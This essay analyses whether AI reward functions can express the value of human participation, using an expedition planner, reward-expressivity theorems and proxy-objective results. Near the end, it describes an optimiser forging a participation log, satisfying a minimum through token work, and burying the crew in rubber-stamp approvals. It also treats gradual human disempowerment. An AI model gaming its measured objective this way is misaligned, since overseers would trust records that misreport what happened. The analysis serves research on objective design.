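In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) makes participation central to both well-being and morality. If well-being were an end state such as pleasure, a government could provide it by putting a happiness drug in the water supply. Tasioulas thinks this leaves out the most important thing, successful engagement in valuable pursuits. The example is not quite fair to his opponents, because drugging people without their consent is wrong for other reasons. His examples from work and politics avoid this problem. A basic income might replace the wages of people who lose their jobs to machines, but not what they got from doing the jobs. Citizens value a say in government both because it leads to better decisions and because it affirms their standing as free and equal members of the community.

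Tasioulas thinks participation matters more in some tasks than in others. In diagnosing cancer, accuracy may be all-important, and it hardly matters whether a doctor or a machine provides it. But he thinks something is lost if a machine sentences a criminal, even if its sentences are less biased. An expedition has tasks of both kinds. Measuring the isotopes in a core is more like diagnosis, but deciding whether to press on after someone breaks a leg is more like sentencing, because the people who bear the consequences have a claim to take part in the decision.

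Between them, these accounts suggest four requirements for participation:

- **A real contribution.** The result must come about partly through what the person does. A control panel wired to nothing fails this, however absorbing it is to operate.
- **Some control.** The person helps to decide what happens. Someone who drills wherever the planner points has contributed but has not decided anything.
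- **Shared intentions.** The members intend to do the thing together, by way of one another's efforts, and do so willingly.
- **Knowledge of one's part.** The members understand what they are doing and what it is for.

Bowman and Poole in *2001*, who don't know their mission's real aim, fail the last of these before HAL harms anyone.

The first requirement is hard to state. Suppose the planner silently watches the crew, ready to correct any mistake. The same cores would then reach the freezer whatever the crew did, so their work makes no difference to the result. But if they drill competently and the planner never steps in, they still seem to have drilled the cores. Participation therefore seems to depend on who caused the result, not on whether it would have happened anyway.

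### Participation as a safeguard

People who value participation only as a means can still have strong reasons to protect it. The simplest is that people catch errors. When Apollo 11 approached the Moon in 1969, its automatic guidance was taking it towards a crater surrounded by boulders, so Neil Armstrong took over and flew to a clearer spot.

To put this into the expedition example, suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the planner will make an error that does damage worth 50 units of results, such as losing the ship. Suppose also that the crew's chance of catching it is p/10. Each unit of participation then prevents an expected loss of

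0.1 × 50 × 1/10 = 0.5 units.

Under the same budget, the planner that maximises results minus expected losses sets p at about 4.47, the same value as when the crew contributed half a unit of results by making repairs. If a better planner has a one-in-fifty chance of error, p falls to about 1. So catching errors justifies a lot of participation while machines are unreliable, but less as they become more reliable.

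*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a different instrumental argument, that participation protects the participants. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human labour and thought, so they can't neglect people too badly without damaging themselves. The second reason is easy to miss because it has always been present. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of national output and payment for labour about 60%, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people.

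If AI systems do most of the work, workers lose their wages and, with them, most of their influence as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. This could happen without any AI rebelling, because firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't. Kulveit and colleagues think people might remain comfortable for some time as the economy grew and their say in it shrank. In a worse case, people could no longer afford land or energy.

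On the expedition, a sponsor who needs the crew has to feed them and listen when they threaten to go home, but passengers cannot make that threat. The planner's calculation above omits this benefit to the crew because it counts only what their participation does for the mission. But being needed guarantees rather little. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies which depended entirely on human labour still seized property and committed genocide. They claim only that dependence left people some influence, and that systems which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

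Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story has almost no politics in it. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and the only feedback they consider makes matters worse. Real people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. Their expectations alone can change the outcome, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička borrows the historian Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it.

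Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist. They reply that a company that gains economic power by replacing workers can use that power to influence the laws and opinions that might have protected those workers. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the slide is inevitable, but he doesn't show that resistance would succeed. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so people are best placed to defend their participation while they still have it.

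### What if only the feeling matters?

Hedonists about well-being believe that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. They can agree that drilling ice cores is good for the crew, as long as the crew enjoy it. Kraut (2024), in a manuscript for the Tanner Lectures, defends a broader view of this type. He sees no value in virtue that never involves conscious thought or feeling, and he objects to counting accomplishment as part of well-being for the same reason. He thinks it would be better to say that a *sense* of accomplishment makes a life go well. His objection is hard to dismiss, because if the glaciologist found the ash layer and never felt anything about it, it is not obvious that finding it did her any good.

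Philosophers have usually argued against such views by citing people's refusal to enter Nozick's machine. Weijers (2013) put the case to students in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, and 66 of 79 chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that this doesn't directly show that reality has final value, since most people might be wrong. The better argument is that so many people care about reality, and the best explanation is that it has final value.

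But attachment to the status quo may explain the answers just as well. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by telling people they were already in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. When the life outside was in a maximum-security prison, only 3 of 24 people, about 13%, chose to leave. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy misleadingly gives this figure as the result of the test without the prison detail. A fairer version said only that life outside would be nothing like the life people knew, and 59% chose to stay in the machine. So people do seem to prefer what they are used to, though less strongly than the 13% suggests.

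Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who had already spent half his time in a machine. About 55% of respondents thought he should choose the machine. Weijers concludes that a fairer test gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter.

Two versions of his experiment differed in whether Boris really took part in what he experienced. In the earlier version, he really made his own decisions and strove for his goals while in the machine, and 75 of 124 people (60%) thought he should connect. In the later version, he only felt as though he did these things, and support fell by about five points, which could easily be chance with groups of this size. If people highly valued real striving and deciding, support should have dropped sharply, so the result still counts against the view that the final value of participation is obvious to everybody.

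A different kind of case, from the philosopher Roger Crisp, avoids the status quo by comparing two lives that feel exactly alike, one real and one spent in a machine. Most people seem to think the real one is better. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that the real life also benefits other people, so we may be judging it morally better rather than better for the person who lives it. This reply doesn't apply to the glaciologist who has both of Nozick's machines, because the world receives the same cores either way. Many people would probably still think she had missed something, though none of these surveys covered her case.

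De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to virtual environments such as Second Life, where people find meaning in simulated experiences. This is good evidence that people don't need physical surroundings to find meaning, but weaker evidence that they need only feelings, because Second Life users really do talk to one another and build things.

### Preferences and costs

Someone who values the satisfaction of preferences can avoid this dispute. On this view, participation is good for people to the extent that they want it. A cook who would rather have stayed at home loses nothing when a machine takes over the galley. This respects people's own judgement about their lives, unlike a view on which peeling potatoes at −30 °C is good for the cook even if he doesn't want to do it.

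Preferences change with circumstances. If a planner gradually takes over the crew's work, the crew may lose their skill, then their confidence, and eventually their wish to do the work. Their preferences would then be satisfied even though they no longer took part. Tasioulas objects to preference views partly because preferences can rest on false information or be adaptations to oppression, so ethics has to ask what we should want as well as what we do want. But a defender of preferences can fairly ask who gets to decide that the crew's new contentment is a mistake.

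Participation also reduces results, and the people who take part don't always bear the loss. In the expedition, the best plan under true utility has m at about 7.07, while the planner that ignores the crew reaches 10, so the crew's participation lowers results by about 2.93 units. If the lost results are a few metres of ice, hardly anyone will mind. If they are doses of a vaccine, other people die, without having been consulted, so that the crew can have meaningful work.

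This objection is strong, but it doesn't show that participation has no final value. A thing can be valuable for its own sake and still be worth less than a life. The objection only rules out protecting participation regardless of what is lost, and Tasioulas already concedes this with his example of cancer diagnosis.

### Should people or robots explore space?

Spaceflight is a useful test of these views because machines already do much of the work. In *Pathways to Exploration* (2014), a committee of the US National Research Council sorted the reasons for sending people into practical ones, such as economic benefits, national prestige and scientific discovery, and aspirational ones, the long-term survival of the species and a shared human destiny to explore. It found that no single reason was enough. The practical benefits aren't unique to human spaceflight, and the aspirational reasons depend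 on values that not everyone holds. But it thought the two kinds together made a case for continuing.

In *The End of Astronauts* (2022), the astrophysicists Donald Goldsmith and Martin Rees argue for exploring space with robots rather than astronauts. Robots cost far less because they need no food or air and don't have to come home, and nobody dies when one crashes. They also improve every decade, unlike astronauts' bodies. Goldsmith and Rees would leave human spaceflight largely to privately funded adventurers who accept the danger.

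Defenders of astronauts often answer that people work faster. In 1972, the Apollo 17 crew drove about 36 kilometres across the Moon in three days, a distance the Mars rover Opportunity took more than nine years to cover. Like other instrumental arguments, this one depends on there being no better means, so if speed were the only reason to send astronauts, a fast enough rover would make them unnecessary. The National Research Council's committee noted that the balance between people and robots in space science keeps shifting with technology, cost and risk.

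Hedonists have little reason to favour sending astronauts for the astronauts' own sake, because so few people would go. Most of the pleasure would have to come from spectators, who might enjoy a good film just as much. A preference view gives more weight to the public's wish that people go, but that wish has to compete with everything else the public wants to buy.

Someone who values participation for its own sake can still agree with Goldsmith and Rees in preferring robots to astronauts, as long as people direct the robots. The team on Earth that runs a rover argues about where to drive and which rock to drill, and understands what the work is for. Its members meet all four requirements, though a passenger in an automated capsule may meet none of them. A probe that picked its own targets and interpreted its own findings would remove participation. Distance gives engineers a reason to build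 such probes, since a signal can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars.

The idea of a shared destiny is harder to classify. Most people will only watch a landing, and watching isn't participation, however moving it is. Citizens who help decide whether their country goes to Mars do have a small part in it, of the democratic kind that Tasioulas describes, but they have the same part in a decision to send robots. If it matters to them that a human being stands on Mars, they probably value being represented there, as supporters do when they say "we won" after watching a match at home.

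Governments have not settled whether taking part is valuable in itself. The United States and China both plan to send astronauts as well as robots to the Moon, and national prestige is a large part of the reason.

### What each view would put in an objective

These views can all support the same expedition today, because the crew are useful, enjoy the work and want to do it. They differ on what an objective should contain, and therefore on what would make a pure optimiser drop participation.

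| View | What the objective should contain | When participation drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure and pain | When something else gives as much pleasure for less |
| Kraut's view | Valuable experiences, including a sense of accomplishment | When a machine can produce the sense without the work |
| Preference satisfaction | Whatever people want, including to take part | When they stop wanting to, or want other things more |
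| Participation as a means to results | Results, with an accurate model of how people help | When machines do as well without them |
| Participation as protection | Results, and people's hold over the institutions they live under | When people have some other reliable hold |
| Participation as a final value | Results and participation, as separate terms | Only when it costs more than it is worth |

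The protective view has a difficulty that the others don't. Kulveit and colleagues think people are safer when institutions depend on them. Adding a term for participation to a planner's objective gives the crew a place on the expedition, but it doesn't make the planner depend on them, and whoever wrote the term can delete it. A good score for participation wouldn't satisfy someone who holds this view, because they would want people to keep the power to change the objective.

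It is easy to confuse the fourth row with the sixth, since a crew who value the work for itself and a crew who only want the cores will both drill. A planner also needs different information for the sixth row than for the first three. It could in principle check pleasure, experiences or satisfied preferences by examining the crew at the end of each day, at least if their preferences concern only how things are at that point. To tell whether the crew took part, it would have to know who did what and who decided.

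Tasioulas doesn't appear in the table because he doubts that any single function belongs there. He thinks that values such as achievement and friendship can be incommensurable, so that some choices are better than others but none is best. For example, teaching may suit someone better than surgery, but they may have several other careers open to them that are no worse than teaching, and no better. If results and participation are incommensurable too, no formula can correctly combine them into one number, including m + p. There would be several acceptable expeditions, and Tasioulas thinks people may have good reason to make such choices themselves, because doing so expresses and develops their characters. Choosing among the expeditions would then be a form of participation too.

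## Can a reward function express the value of taking part?

Suppose two expeditions bring back identical ice cores and everyone returns in good health. On one, the crew chose the sites, drilled the ice and argued about what they found. On the other, the crew slept while a machine did all the work. An objective that depends only on the final state must score the two expeditions equally, because they differ only in their histories.

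Strictly, the final states would differ a little, because the crew who worked would have blisters and memories. A designer could reward those, but a machine could produce them in other ways, much as Nozick's experience machine gives its user the memory of writing a novel. Anyone who thinks participation has final value cares about the drilling itself.

So the objective has to depend on the history. Researchers in reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which agents learn from numerical rewards, have worked out in some detail which preferences about histories a reward function can express.

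### Rewards without memory

In reinforcement learning, an agent moves through a series of states, takes an action in each and receives a reward after each action. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. Training pushes the policy towards the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Most systems use Markov rewards, partly because standard planning and learning methods work well with them.

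A Markov reward can distinguish the two crews if it is given during the mission. For example, the planner could get a point each time it hands a drilling job to the crew, and none while they sleep. This would be enough if participation were a quantity that builds up, such as hours at the drill. The difficulty starts when the value of one step depends on other steps.

Suppose an expedition has two jobs, drilling a core and then analysing it. Each job adds 3 units of results if the machine does it and none if the crew do. The crew would hate to have no part at all, so doing one job is worth 5 units to them, and doing both is still worth only 5.

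| Who drills | Who analyses | Results | Value of taking part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Machine | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Crew | Machine | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Machine | Crew | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Crew | Crew | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best plans give the crew exactly one job, and it doesn't matter which. No Markov reward can rank both of these plans above the two that give the crew both jobs or neither. A Markov reward sets four amounts: one for each job when the crew do it and one for each job when the machine does it. The two good plans together use each amount once, and so do the two bad plans, so both pairs have the same total. But if each good plan beat each bad plan, the good pair would have a higher total. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks both amounts for analysis by the same factor.

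Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use an abstract version of this example, in which an agent with two states and two actions should take each action exactly once. They consider defining a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. For each definition, they prove that some task in some environment has no Markov reward that captures it. They assume policies that don't randomise and a finite number of states, and they judge a reward by the total it gives from the starting state. The proof shows only that some environments contain such a task, although *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates the result as applying to every environment.

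A designer could try to get round the problem by giving the planner 4 points if the crew drill, 2 if they analyse and 3 for each job the machine does. The plan in which the crew drill and the machine analyses then scores 7, more than any other, so the planner chooses one of the two best plans. But the designer has decided in advance which job the crew will do. If a gale keeps them indoors during the drilling, the planner will give the analysis to the machine as well, because that earns 3 points instead of 2. The crew then do nothing, although letting them analyse the core would have been just as good as the original plan.

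The same trick works for any fixed policy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a designer can give the agent a reward of +1 when it does what the policy prescribes and −1 when it does anything else. This helps little with participation, because the designer must first decide every move of the expedition, which leaves the crew nothing to decide.

To measure how common these failures are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could capture some of the sets but not all. The proportion they could capture fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The environments were tiny and the tasks random, so the results are weak evidence about real expeditions. But people can share work in many very different ways, and that kind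 of variety made the rewards fail more often.

### Adding a record to the state

The designer can fix this by storing part of the history in the state. For the two jobs, one entry is enough, recording whether the crew have done a job yet. The designer can then give a reward of 5 for the crew's first job, nothing for their second and 3 for each job the machine does. The totals match the table, and the reward still depends only on the current state and action.

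A longer record could list who chose each site, who drilled and who interpreted the results. It would distinguish the sleeping crew from the working crew even if the planner received its whole reward at the end.

Recording everything is impractical. If each of 90 days can go only two ways, there are about 10²⁷ possible histories, and a learning agent would almost never see the same one twice. A count of the days the crew drilled has only 91 possible values, but it omits who chose the sites. Whoever designs the record has to decide which parts of the history matter, so the record can also leave out attributes that matter.

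Someone must also define the entries, including whether the crew counts as drilling when a crew member presses a button and the machine does the rest, or when the machine drills while a crew member watches and could stop it. Instruments can detect who moved the drill and perhaps who picked the site. They are much worse at detecting whether the crew understood the work or intended to do it together, which were two of the requirements for participation. The crew could fill in a questionnaire, but tired people may tick whatever lets them finish soonest.

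The sleeping crew's planner would get the same reward for a forged log as for a true one, because the reward depends on what the log contains. A pure optimiser therefore has a reason to forge the log if that is easier than waking the crew.

### When do goals reduce to reward?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of some numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the exact conditions preferences must meet for this to hold. It starts from preferences between histories, including gambles between them, so the way something comes about can matter.

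Four of their five conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** preferences don't go round in circles.
- **Independence:** if the person prefers A to B, they also prefer a gamble between A and some third option to the same gamble with B in place of A.
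- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If preferences satisfy these four, some function gives each history a utility. The reward for a step can then be the change in utility from adding that step to the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so they express the value of participation wherever it occurs. But Bowling and colleagues point out that computing such a reward may require remembering the entire past, which an agent or observer with limited memory can't do.

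A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, called temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step before two possible futures must multiply the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step. The past can therefore weaken a preference about the future but can't reverse it. The two-job expedition breaks this rule, because giving the analysis to the crew raises the total from 6 to 8 if the machine drilled, but lowers it from 8 to 5 if the crew drilled.

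Adding a record to the state resolves this reversal, but it doesn't help a person whose preferences violate the first four axioms, because a missing record doesn't cause those violations.

People who care about participation can have reasons to reject those axioms. If results and participation are incommensurable, as Tasioulas suspects, preferences may not be complete. Having no ranking differs from indifference, because a tiny improvement to either option would give an indifferent person a reason to choose it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper, concludes that encoding goals in a reward function rules out incommensurable values.

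Giving participation strict priority violates continuity. Suppose participation always comes first and results only break ties. A plan with m = 8 and p = 6 is then better than one with m = 7 and p = 6, which is better than one with m = 8.66 and p = 5. No gamble between the best and worst of these plans is exactly as good as the middle one. Any chance of the worst plan brings expected participation below 6, which makes the gamble worse than the middle plan, and without that chance the gamble is simply the best plan, which is better than the middle one.

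### Minimum levels of participation

Strict priority may seem fanatical, and many people would prefer to set a minimum level of participation and maximise results above it. This causes trouble too, because it violates independence. Suppose a sponsor requires expected participation of at least 3. The sponsor prefers m = 8 and p = 6, which meets the requirement, to m = 10 and p = 0, which doesn't. A coin toss between these two plans has expected participation of 3, which meets the requirement, and expected results of 9. The sponsor therefore prefers the toss to getting the better plan for certain, even though the toss can only lead to that plan or the worse one. An expedition that tossed the coin would also exclude its crew completely half the time. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for constrained objectives in general.

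Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a more general result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*. Suppose an agent has several reward functions, such as one for results and one for participation, and a rule that ranks policies by their expected totals. If a single Markov reward gives the same ranking, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. A single Markov reward can express m + p, provided that results and participation each build up step by step. It cannot express strict priorities, minimum levels or a rule that judges a policy by its worse attribute, except in degenerate cases such as a minimum that every policy meets.

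A weighted sum can still match the effect of a minimum for one particular budget. Under the expedition's usual limit, m² + p² ≤ 100, requiring p to be at least 6 gives a best plan of m = 8 and p = 6. Maximising m + 0.75p gives the same plan. But if the budget falls to 50, maximising the weighted sum reduces the crew's participation to about 4.24, whereas the minimum would have kept it at 6 and cut results to about 3.74.

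The two objectives also rank inferior plans differently. The weighted sum gives 10 to the plan with m = 10 and p = 0, and 9.25 to the plan with m = 7 and p = 3. Someone who wants p to be at least 6 could reasonably prefer the second plan, because its p is closer to 6. Skalse and Abate insist on matching the whole ranking because training rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the other policies affects what the agent does.

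Learning algorithms that handle strict priorities and minimum levels already exist. A designer who wants to guarantee the crew a minimum level of participation can use one of these instead of searching for a single reward function that gives the same ranking.

### Being able to take part

Some of what people want from participation never appears in a record of what happened. A crew may want to be able to take over the drill at any time, even if they never do. Skalse and Abate call tasks with this kind of requirement modal, because they concern what is possible as well as what happens. Their example is an instruction that an agent should always be *able* to return to where it started, without having to do so.

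They prove that in any single known environment, an ordinary reward can replace a modal one. The designer works out every state from which the crew could take over and penalises all the others. But if the modal reward really depends on what is possible, no single ordinary reward can replace it in every environment. A list of states that is right for one hut may be wrong for another where the manual controls are behind a locked door. The designer therefore has to know the environment in advance, yet reinforcement learning is useful largely because agents can learn about environments their designers don't know.

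A longer record wouldn't solve this, because it would still contain only what happened. Suppose one planner would let the crew decide what to do if the drill jammed, and another would lock them out. The drill never jams, so their histories are identical. Bowling and colleagues assume that two policies are equally good if they produce the same histories. That makes sense for many engineering tasks, but the crew would have less say under the second planner even if they never found out. Treating the planners as equal leaves out some of the control that participation involves. To include it, the designer would have to score what the planner would do if the drill jammed, for example by testing it in a simulation.

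### Different time horizons

Results and participation may also matter over different periods. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day's play is worth 0.5 and a day's work 0.3. Each day of delay halves the value of play but reduces the value of work by only a tenth. Playing forever is worth 1.00 in total, working forever 3.00, and playing for one day before working forever 3.20. So the person plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The same calculation applies the next day, so they play again and never start work.

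A planner could keep a crew idle in the same way. Letting the machine drill brings results today, while the benefits of teaching the crew to drill come over several seasons. Every morning, the best plan may be to use the machine again and start the lessons tomorrow.

Pitis proves that, under plausible axioms, a Markov reward cannot in general combine objectives that may discount the future at different rates. The axioms include consistency over time, so what an agent wants today for tomorrow must match what it will want tomorrow. His repair adds one number per objective to the state. In his example, a person chooses between work and play. After the first day of play, the weight on play falls to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9. Starting work now then scores 2.70, against 2.68 for playing one more day, so the person works.

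This makes the planner teach the crew as promised, but it also applies the weights chosen on the first day to every later day. Pitis thinks people shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' preferences, and suggests letting the old weights gradually fade. A crew needs something similar, since a planner that kept strictly to what they wanted in harbour would give them no say once they had seen the ice.

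### Recent extensions and disputes

Abel and Ho compare a reward function to a sentence and the preferences it represents to the sentence's meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and two reward functions have the same meaning if they produce the same ranking. Abel and Ho also describe work from 2025 that expands the ways goals can be expressed. Ávila Pires and colleagues study methods suited to goals such as keeping a running total within a range, which could express "enough participation, but not so much that the crew are exhausted". Davidson and colleagues represent goals as small programs that produce rewards.

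*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem of Bowling and colleagues on its own terms, but argues that evolution involves a kind of goal-directed behaviour that the reward hypothesis doesn't capture. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes replacing reward functions with equations for whether an agent can meet its goals and constraints, arguing that maximising reward makes plans hard to interpret and restricts the possible solutions. This objection is mainly about which tools are useful, and a reward function could exist for a goal even if it were a poor way to plan.

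Cross and colleagues cite work by Pitis and by Skalse and Abate as challenging the claim that maximising a reward can fully describe human preferences, though only "under specific formalizations". That qualification matters because letting the reward depend on history removes the obstacle in the two-job example and in Pitis's, but not the obstacles from incommensurable values, strict priorities or abilities that nobody uses.

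### Consequentialising

Moral philosophers use a repair much like adding a record to the state. Consequentialists judge acts by how good their outcomes are. Critics object that some ways of reaching a good outcome are wrong, such as breaking a promise. A consequentialist can reply that the broken promise is part of the outcome and makes it worse. Philosophers call this move consequentialising. It turns a rule against excluding the crew into a ranking that places outcomes lower if someone excluded the crew. Unlike an engineer, the philosopher can include any fact about the history without saying how to measure it.

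Neth accepts consequentialising without limit, because his argument about proxies requires only that a true utility function exist, not that people can write it down. But if every moral rule can be consequentialised, we learn very little about participation from being able to fit it into a ranking of outcomes.

The philosopher Campbell Brown argued in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that not every moral theory can be restated as a consequentialist one. On his definition, a consequentialist theory must use one ranking of outcomes for all agents and must always permit at least one of the available acts. This excludes theories that give different people different aims and theories that allow for choices where every option is wrong.

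The demand for one shared ranking affects how the planner treats the crew. Suppose the planner can stop the sponsor from shutting two people out of the laboratory, but only by shutting out the glaciologist. If exclusion is equally bad whoever does it, one exclusion is better than two, so the planner should shut her out. A rule against the planner excluding anyone would forbid this. A designer can preserve that rule by giving the planner an objective that penalises only its own exclusions. Brown wouldn't count this as consequentialism, but an engineer can still use it. The designer has to choose between the two objectives, because deciding to "include participation" doesn't settle which one to use.

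Moral dilemmas are harder to preserve in a reward function. When every option wrongs the crew, a pure optimiser picks the one that scores highest, and nothing in its choice shows that the crew has a complaint.

### Who has to know the function?

The claim that a reward function can express the value of taking part could mean that some function ranks histories correctly, that people can write that function down, or that a machine can compute it. People often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it supported the others.

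Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward function exists under certain conditions and describe an efficient algorithm that constructs one from preferences, but someone has to supply the preferences. Abel and colleagues have fast algorithms that find a Markov reward for a task or determine that none exists, but their running time grows with the length of the task's description. If either the crew or the machine can do each of 30 jobs, there are more than a billion ways to divide the work, too many for anyone to sort into acceptable and unacceptable one by one. A short rule would avoid the sorting but might leave something out, which is Neth's dilemma of broad and narrow functions again.

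People can also write down a function that a machine can't evaluate, such as "Give one point for every job the crew do with an understanding of what it is for", because no sensor detects understanding. Bowling and colleagues allow for such cases by separating what the designer observes from what the agent observes. The designer may see more, and can send the agent a reward that the agent couldn't have computed.

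The crew could supply the score by telling the planner each evening how much they had really taken part that day, so nobody would need to write a formula for it. This works best for days that have already happened. To compare plans in advance, the planner has to predict scores that the crew haven't given, including for arrangements they have never tried.

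## What would an optimiser do with participation once it is written in?

Even if the designers of the expedition's planner can score how much the crew take part as a number, p, they still have to decide how the planner should use it. They could add p to the results with a weight, require a minimum, or rank one value above the other, and a pure optimiser may choose a different plan in each case. Some of these plans get much worse if the planner can raise p without letting the crew take part.

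### Choosing a weight

The obvious design is to maximise m + wp, where w is the number of units of results that the designers think a unit of participation is worth. Under the budget m² + p² ≤ 100, the planner chooses

m = 10/√(1 + w²) and p = 10w/√(1 + w²).

True utility is m + p, so the correct weight is 1.

| Weight (w) | Results (m) | Participation (p) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
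| 0.1 | 9.95 | 1.00 | 10.95 |
| 0.5 | 8.94 | 4.47 | 13.42 |
| 1 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 2 | 4.47 | 8.94 | 13.42 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 9.95 | 10.95 |

Giving participation a weight of 0.1 gets the crew a small part in the work, but leaves true utility below its starting value of 12. So an objective can include participation and still leave the expedition worse off than it would be with no planner.

The designers do have plenty of room for error. Any weight between about 0.23 and 4.31 gives higher true utility than the starting point, and a weight that is wrong by a factor of two in either direction lowers true utility by only 0.73 units, about 5% of the best possible total.

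This tolerance depends on the shape of the budget. Because of the squares, an extra unit of participation reduces results by less when the crew are doing less, so even a small weight on participation preserves some of it. Suppose instead that the expedition has 12 days, and that each day can produce either one unit of results or one unit of participation. The planner then gives every day to the machine if the weight is 0.99 and every day to the crew if it is 1.01, so no weight will reliably give people some of each if that is what they want.

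### Objectives that count everything and still fail

Cross and colleagues define a tradeoff proxy as any objective, not just a weighted sum, that includes every attribute people care about and rises whenever one of them rises, but may trade them off at the wrong rates. In their example, an AI agent runs a restaurant and has accurate data on the number of meals served and on customer satisfaction. Cheaper ingredients allow more meals but make customers less happy. Some objectives that rise with both attributes are still highest when the agent sacrifices satisfaction completely.

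Their theorem concerns the frontier, the set of states in which raising any attribute requires lowering another. They call an objective η-catastrophic if optimising it ever harder, by any method and from any starting point, eventually brings expected true utility down to η or lower. If the set of feasible states is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some point on the frontier has a true utility of η or less.

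For the expedition, the frontier is the curve from m = 10, p = 0 to m = 0, p = 10. True utility is lowest at the two ends, where it is 10. By the theorem, then, some objective always rises with participation and still leads to a plan without any. One example is

m + p²/20.

Every increase in participation raises this objective, but the first few raise it very little. The plan with m = 10 and p = 0 scores highest, at 10, while the plan with m = 8 and p = 6 scores 9.8. A designer who thought small amounts of participation hardly count might well write an objective like this.

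The theorem also limits the damage, because optimising a tradeoff proxy always leads to the frontier and so can't bring the expedition's true utility below 10. It could drive true utility to its lowest possible value only if some point on the frontier had no feasible state below it, meaning no state that is worse in some attribute and better in none. Cross and colleagues think this is possible but not very natural. The expedition has no such point, because a plan with no results and no participation is below all the others.

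They prove harsher results for objectives that are wrong about particular states. In their railway example, an agent controls two switches at a junction that two trains are approaching. People give a value of 0.9 to the state in which both trains go straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the states in which only one turns, and 0 to the state in which both turn and crash. The agent's values are the same, except that it gives the crash a value of 1, so it crashes the trains. This agent would pass any test that allowed it to be wrong about a quarter of the states.

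More generally, if the number of states is finite and people rate none of them as perfect, an objective that is wrong about only one state can still be catastrophic. Ten switches have 1,024 states, so an error rate of about 0.1% is enough to cause a catastrophe. The expedition has the same problem, because even 20 jobs can be divided between the crew and the machine in more than a million ways. The designers could check the planner's values for nearly all of these divisions and miss one whose score is far too high, and a pure optimiser would choose that one.

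Cross and colleagues also consider worlds that vary continuously. However strict the test, they can construct a catastrophic objective that passes it by adding a very thin spike to the true values at the worst state. They admit that this objective isn't particularly natural, and expect most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people. Estimating how likely a catastrophic objective is would require a probability for each objective that training might produce. One could assume that training favours simple objectives, but they point out that the estimate would then depend on how one measures simplicity.

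### Requiring a minimum

The designers can avoid choosing a rate of exchange by requiring p to be at least 6 and letting the planner maximise results. This gives the familiar plan with m = 8 and p = 6, which has a true utility of 14. The minimum doesn't have to be exactly right, since any value between about 2.3 and 9.7 gives a higher true utility than the starting point.

However, the minimum also becomes a maximum, because the planner never spends resources on participation above 6 when they could go into results. Suppose a supply ship doubles the budget to 200. The best plan now has m and p both at 10, for a true utility of 20. The planner instead keeps p at 6 and raises m to 12.8, for a true utility of 18.8.

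### Token work

These calculations assume that the planner receives an accurate figure for participation. A real planner would receive a measurement, such as the hours that crew members work or the number of decisions they approve. Let t be token work, which raises this measurement but has no value to anyone. Measured participation is then p + t. Token work is cheap, so let the budget be

m² + p² + t²/100 ≤ 100.

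If the planner has to keep measured participation at 6 or more, it chooses t = 5.94, p = 0.06 and m = 9.98. True utility falls to 10.04, almost what it would have been if the objective had left participation out. Six units of real participation would have used 36 units of the budget, whereas this mixture of t and p uses about 0.36. Anyone who read the planner's records would find that it had met the requirement.

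Token work could consist of invented tasks. The crew might copy temperatures into a notebook every hour even though the instruments already record them, or drill cores that nobody will ever analyse. This work would keep them busy without contributing to the result.

Participation could also consist of formal sign-offs. The planner might send the crew 200 decisions a day, each with a recommendation and a one-minute deadline. The crew would officially decide everything but have very little control, because they wouldn't have time to understand the decisions.

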